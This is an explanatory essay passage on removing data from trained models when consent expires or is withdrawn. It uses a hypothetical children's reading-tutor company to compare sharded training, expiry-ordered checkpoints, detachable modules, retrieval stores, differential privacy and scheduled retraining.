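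Requests like Alice's weaken some formal guarantees. A well-known method divides the training data at random among several smaller models, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one of them. Cianfarani and Cohen report an earlier proof that the method's guarantee fails when people choose what to withdraw after seeing the model. Roughly, if families withdraw only when the tutor recites their child's words, which recordings remain depends partly on how the data was divided. A fresh division would not have this link to the remaining recordings, so the result no longer has the same distribution as a newly trained model.

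The order of withdrawals can also reveal information about deleted data. Cohen and colleagues describe a message board where somebody withdraws Alice's message, then withdraws Bob's if Alice's mentioned Bob, or Charlie's if it didn't. Anyone who sees whose message was withdrawn second can tell whether Alice's mentioned Bob.

Cianfarani and Cohen also measured how much a determined group could damage a model. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and removed 9,000 of them, retraining after every thousand:

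| How the group chose the pictures | Accuracy after 9,000 removals |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By estimated value to the model, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| By estimated value, ranked again after each round | 62.7% |

Few parents would resemble the last group, who needed to know the whole dataset and wanted to do harm. But families who follow the news might still withdraw together after a scandal, and the tutor could suddenly lose most of its recordings of one accent. One approximate method, SCRUB, lost far less accuracy than retraining did, but a model that stays more accurate than a retrained one may still be benefiting from the withdrawn pictures.

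The loss of a formal guarantee seems fixable with better techniques, since researchers have used differential privacy to extend guarantees to withdrawal requests that depend on the model. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a model trained on less data will often be worse. But Cianfarani and Cohen tested only one dataset and one kind of network, and they didn't let the company in their experiment collect new pictures, as a real one could, so a company shouldn't use the 62.7% figure as a reason to restrict withdrawals.

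### Copies and descendants

Everything so far assumes that the company controls the model. But it published the tutor's weights in 2028, so a removal in 2030 changes only the company's own copy. No better editing method would fix this, because none can alter a file on another person's computer.

The company could offer a cleaned version for new downloads, but whoever downloads it can train it further. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions about hacking. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. Representation misdirection, an unlearning method, lowered that to 28.7%, not far above guessing. They then trained the model on four fifths of the removed material and tested it on the rest, and its score rose to 54.6%. The answers it recovered were not in the further training, so they must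 have remained in the weights after unlearning.

A removal can also be undone unintentionally. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks had this effect. A toymaker who downloads the cleaned tutor in 2031 and adapts it to recognise the names of toys might bring back parts of the child's data without knowing that the company had removed them.

Removal techniques are improving. Xiao and colleagues found that common methods mostly change the few directions in a model's internal representations that vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Their method focuses on the many directions that vary less. In its best combination with two other techniques, the model's score on hacking knowledge was 25.9% after removal and rose only to 31.6% after relearning, with little loss of general knowledge. This is the best evidence that removal from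 open weights can last, but it may not carry over to a withdrawal, because the test removed knowledge of a subject rather than one person's records.

Better removal from the 2027 model wouldn't change the models that other developers have already fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. Those developers would have to do their own removal, and most wouldn't have the recordings they'd need.

Publishing a cleaned version might make matters worse for the child. Many people would still have the 2028 weights and could compare them with the new release. With edited language models, such a comparison was enough to reconstruct most of the removed text. If the company wants to replace the open model, it should therefore train the replacement from scratch without the recordings and, before releasing it, test what a comparison with the old weights would reveal.

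## Training arranged so that consent can end

Expiry is much easier to plan for than withdrawal, because before a training run a company can look up when each consent expires but can't know which families will withdraw theirs. From the start, it can keep the data it must remove early separate from the rest. For withdrawals, it can at least limit how much of the training it would have to repeat.

### Sharded training

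The best-known design of this kind is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). It works like this:

1. The company divides its training data into separate parts called shards. Each record goes into only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
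3. It also divides each shard into slices. A model trains on the first slice, then on the first and second together, and so on. Before each new slice, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
4. In use, every model makes a prediction, and the software combines them by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
5. When somebody withdraws, the company deletes the record, returns to the last checkpoint from before that record's slice, and retrains that one model from there.

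Suppose the reading-tutor company trains ten models on ten equal shards and keeps all of one child's clips in the same shard. One withdrawal then means retraining at most one model, on about a tenth of the data. If $K$ families chosen at random withdraw before the company next retrains, the average number of shards they affect is:

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^K)$$

Here $0.9^K$ is the chance that a particular shard contains none of them.

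| Withdrawals handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 88% |
| 50 | 9.95 | 99.5% |

The saving disappears quickly, so the method suits a company that gets few withdrawals or handles each one as it arrives. It also depends on keeping a family's data together. If the company scattered one child's 200 clips at random, a single withdrawal would almost certainly affect all ten shards.

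Slices help less than shards. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that even with a very large number of slices, the company must repeat about two thirds of the shard's original training, on average, after one withdrawal. An early slice takes little compute to train, but if someone withdraws data from it, the company must also repeat all the training that came after it.

Sharding can also make the combined model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight withdrawals from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 kinds of picture, they were only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points even when any of the model's five best guesses counted as correct. Starting from a model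 already trained on public pictures helped a great deal. In one such test with ten shards, the accuracy of the model's single best guess fell by about four points.

On small tasks, the method can work with many more shards. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports tests on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type. Going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. But as *SoK* points out, more shards mean more models to train and maintain.

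That is a serious problem for large language models, because a chatbot built from ten full-sized models would have to run all ten to produce each word. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such methods "rarely practical" for modern language models because they need specialised training systems and much more storage. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have mostly applied them to the further training of an existing model, where there is far less data to divide.

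In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) leave the existing model's weights unchanged and train small additional layers one after another, adding a slice of data each time. To remove a record, the company switches off every layer that learned from its slice. Llama 2 13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, scored 51.6% on a test of general knowledge when trained this way and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The method can't remove anything the original model learned before fine-tuning. That may be acceptable for the tutor company if it fine-tunes another developer's speech model, since the children's recordings would be used only in fine-tuning.

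SISA's guarantee can fail when people withdraw because of how the model behaves. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) fixes this by drawing each shard independently, so one record may be in several shards. Expiry dates avoid the problem because the families and the company set them before anyone has seen the model.

### Training the earliest-expiring data last

A company can arrange the slices so that an expiry needs no retraining. Suppose the tutor company had offered families consents that ended in 2029, 2031 or 2035. It would train first on the recordings it may use longest and add the others in reverse order of expiry:

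| Checkpoint | Consents behind the recordings it learned from | Last year of use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Those ending in 2035 | 2035 |
| B | Those ending in 2035 and 2031 | 2031 |
| C | All three groups | 2029 |

When the first consents expire, the company deletes those recordings and checkpoint C, and switches to checkpoint B. Since B was never trained on the expired recordings, nobody has to remove anything from it. The company could do this with a single model, because it needs shards only to limit how much retraining a withdrawal requires. It also wouldn't need a checkpoint for every date. If it grouped consents by the quarter in which they expire and dropped each group on its first expiry date, it would delete no recording more than about three months early.

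The company has to plan the whole run this way. Ordinary training often goes through the data several times. By the end of the first pass, the model has learned from every recording, so every later checkpoint has learned from the expired ones. The company also has to finish each checkpoint properly, which includes applying any corrections it made to C after training. Even then, B will probably make more mistakes than C because it learned from fewer children.

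An experiment by Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, shows how much the order matters. The method records every detail of a training run so that software can later repeat it from a checkpoint without the deleted records. On a small language model, removing 1% of the data from late in the run meant repeating 41% of the steps. Removing 1% from the middle meant repeating 80%, and removing a random 5% meant starting again from the beginning. With a single pass through the data and a checkpoint exactly where it is needed, the expected share for $m$ randomly placed records is about:

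$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

With checkpoints, removing one record means repeating half the training run on average, and removing 20 means repeating about 95% of it. Checkpoints therefore help little with scattered withdrawals unless the company also uses shards, but they work well for data it has put at the end of the run.

Ordering by expiry makes some withdrawals require more retraining. A family whose consent runs until 2035 is in the first slice, so if it withdraws in 2028, the company has to retrain that shard from the start. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this problem by training several copies with the slices in different orders and using whichever copy the removal affects least. In one test with eight copies, the system handled 1.6 times as many removals as SISA before it needed full retraining. This method requires more training at the beginning.

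A company could also try to predict who will withdraw. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a service in three countries with different withdrawal rates and put the people most likely to leave into a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal shards. They warn that people who get unfair predictions from a model may be more likely to withdraw, and that grouping their data could make the predictions less fair. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) prepares the model during training for the removal of data that managers have marked as likely to go. An expiry date is a much better basis for marking data than a guess from a family's nationality or age.

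Old checkpoints are a risk. After a withdrawal, the company has to delete the finished model and every checkpoint it saved after the recording entered training.

### Modules that can be detached

Another design gives each dataset its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model trained on public text. Each owner of a private dataset takes a copy, adds a module called an expert, and trains only that module and its entry in the router, the component that chooses which modules process each token. The developer then joins all the modules to the public model. To remove a dataset, the developer takes out its module and router entry. Shi and colleagues say this guarantees complete removal, and they mention the expiry of data usage rights as a reason to remove a dataset.

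The loss in performance was moderate. In a test with three private datasets, the public model alone scored 36.9 on average and FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on the pooled data scored 51.5 with about twice as much computing as FlexOlmo, but only 46.3 with the same amount of computing and half the data. In a larger version, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks.

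The guarantee does not fully hold if the developer uses an optional final step described by Shi and colleagues, which adjusts the whole router using public documents similar to the private ones. If the developer later removes one private dataset, the remaining router entries still reflect that dataset's influence on the adjustment. A strict developer would repeat the step without that dataset or skip the step entirely. Skipping it lowered the score from 47.8 to 46.7.

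Removing a module cleanly is harder when modules share more of the model. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) used separate modules to teach an existing chatbot mathematics, coding, tool use and safety. The resulting model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 achieved by repeating the later stages of training on everything. But freezing all the shared layers had made the modules much worse, so the researchers let those layers change in some stages and averaged the results. Deleting the mathematics module would therefore leave its contribution in the averaged layers. A developer that had kept the separate versions could recalculate the average without that contribution, but would also have to retrain the router.

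Modules take up a lot of memory, although *FlexMoRE* (2026) reports that smaller ones kept or improved FlexOlmo's results on most tests with a third of the memory. Fixed categories can also limit what a model learns from data that doesn't fit into one of them, according to *EMO* (2026). The tutor company would probably do best with one module for each expiry year. A module for each child would have too little data to learn much, and the company would need thousands of them.

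Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divide a model much more finely. They trained a language model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used the same 500 shared units plus its own selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. The model tended to store facts found in only one article in that article's selection, and facts from many articles in the shared units. Switching off an article's selection removed most of what the model had learned only from that article, and the result closely matched retraining without the article. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests.

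The removal also lasted in a separate test with the Harry Potter books. When Ghosal and colleagues trained the model further on part of the text, it relearned the rest no faster than a model that had never seen the books. An ordinary model edited with the preference-based method recovered within ten training steps.

This comes close to giving each person a switch, but switching units off leaves their weights in the model. The software uses an article's title to select its units, so anyone with the published weights and the title could presumably turn them back on. The developer can instead set those units permanently to zero, but other articles use them too. If each removal erased 100 random units out of 8,000, 80 removals would erase about 63% of the total. The design therefore seems better suited to a company that keeps its weights private and retrains before many people have withdrawn.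 Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested larger models or the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The developer also has to decide before training what counts as a separate source.

### Personal data outside the weights

Some products need personal data only when they answer a particular person. Their developers can keep the data in a searchable store instead of training on it. When a user asks a question, the software finds the relevant records and adds them to the model's prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Once consent ends, the company deletes the records and their entries in the search index.

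This approach would suit a chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations. If each conversation is stored with an expiry date, the software could stop retrieving it when the user's consent ends, even if deletion takes another week. The approach could also replace some fine-tuning. Abdullah X describes work by Muresanu and colleagues, who adapt a model by putting examples in the prompt, so they can remove an example exactly and with little computation.

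The tutor could use a store to remember that a child confuses "b" and "d", but it would need training on many children's voices to learn how nine-year-olds generally speak. A mistake in the store's access rules could also put one family's records into another family's answer. And if the company later trains on logs of the conversations, the personal data in them enters the weights after all.

### Limiting each person's influence from the start

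If the tutor company applied differentially private training to whole families instead of single clips, each training step would use an update like this:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{n} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise} \right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the change to the weights computed from family $i$'s recordings. The software shortens any change longer than $C$, sums the changes from all $n$ families and adds random noise large enough to hide any one family's change. The company can then calculate an epsilon that covers all of a family's recordings together in the finished model.

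*VaultGemma* (2025) presents what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. The model's developers detected no memorisation, but it was less capable than models trained without differential privacy. A speech recogniser trained this way would probably lose the most accuracy on unusual voices. If only three children in the dataset have a particular stammer, a method that hides each child's contribution also makes the stammer hard to learn.

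Differentially private training produces a model that would have been much the same without any one person's data. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that this does not make withdrawal unnecessary, because the person's influence is small but not zero, and a model with an epsilon of zero could not learn from anybody. That objection seems too strict for a single family. With a low enough epsilon, nobody could recover anything useful about the child from the weights, which is a good reason to let the company keep running the model.

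But the limit applies only to one family's effect on one model. If half of the families withdraw, the model may still depend heavily on data from people who have left. The limits also add up when a company reuses data. Three models trained on the same recordings with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined limit of 3 for someone who can examine all of them. Differentially private training doesn't protect the recordings themselves, and a parent may want to withdraw for reasons other than a possible leak, such as the company starting to sell voice clones. It makes withdrawal less urgent for existing models, but the company still has to delete the files and leave them out of later runs. For a company that intends to publish its weights, it's probably the most useful of these methods, because every copy of the model keeps the protection.

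### Retraining and retirement on a schedule

In the simplest design, which needs no special kind of model, the company leaves expired and withdrawn data out of its next training run and retires old models on dates it has announced. Suppose the tutor company started training a new model every 1 March and retired the previous one on 30 June. If a parent withdrew on 28 February 2029, the company would retire the last model trained on the recordings four months later. If the parent withdrew on 2 March, the new model would already be training on the recordings, and the wait would be almost 16 months. The average wait would be about ten months.

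Nobody has to wait when consent expires on a set date, because before each run the company checks when it will retire the new model and leaves out every recording whose consent ends before then. On this schedule, a five-year consent would cover three or four models, and a two-year consent at most one. About a third of the families who gave two-year consent would contribute to no models, because too little time would remain by the first 1 March after they consented. A company that offers such short consents would have to retrain more often or retire its models sooner.

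A ten-month wait is reasonable only if the model reveals nothing about the child, and the schedule can't retire copies that other people have downloaded.

The company should start each training run from the original recordings, not from last year's cleaned dataset. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) points out that developers often remove near-duplicates before training, so deleting one record can bring back another that it had displaced. If two children read the same sentence almost identically and the company used only the first clip, the first family's withdrawal would return the second clip to the dataset. To restore such clips exactly, the company has to keep them while they are unused, and it needs valid consent for that too. For the tutor, it would be simpler to discard them and accept a slightly different dataset.

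Large AI companies now release new models every few weeks or months, but a new release may still depend on withdrawn data because it isn't necessarily trained from scratch. Morrison and colleagues explain that developers often update an existing model because retraining is expensive and requires the whole original training system. If a company fine-tunes the same base model four times in a year, a blog used to train that base remains part of the training data behind all four releases. Chats used only for fine-tuning can be dropped at the next release, provided the company returns to the untouched base and doesn't reuse the old chatbot's weights or outputs. A retirement schedule should therefore give dates for base models as well as for releases.

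Many companies can afford to retrain a small base model. Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model, which has seven billion weights, on 512 Nvidia H100 chips in three days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that is about $74,000. The largest models cost far more, so their developers will want to keep each base for longer. The tutor company could fine-tune a speech model afresh every year for much less, but if another developer made the base, the company would depend on that developer to deal with withdrawals from the base's training data.
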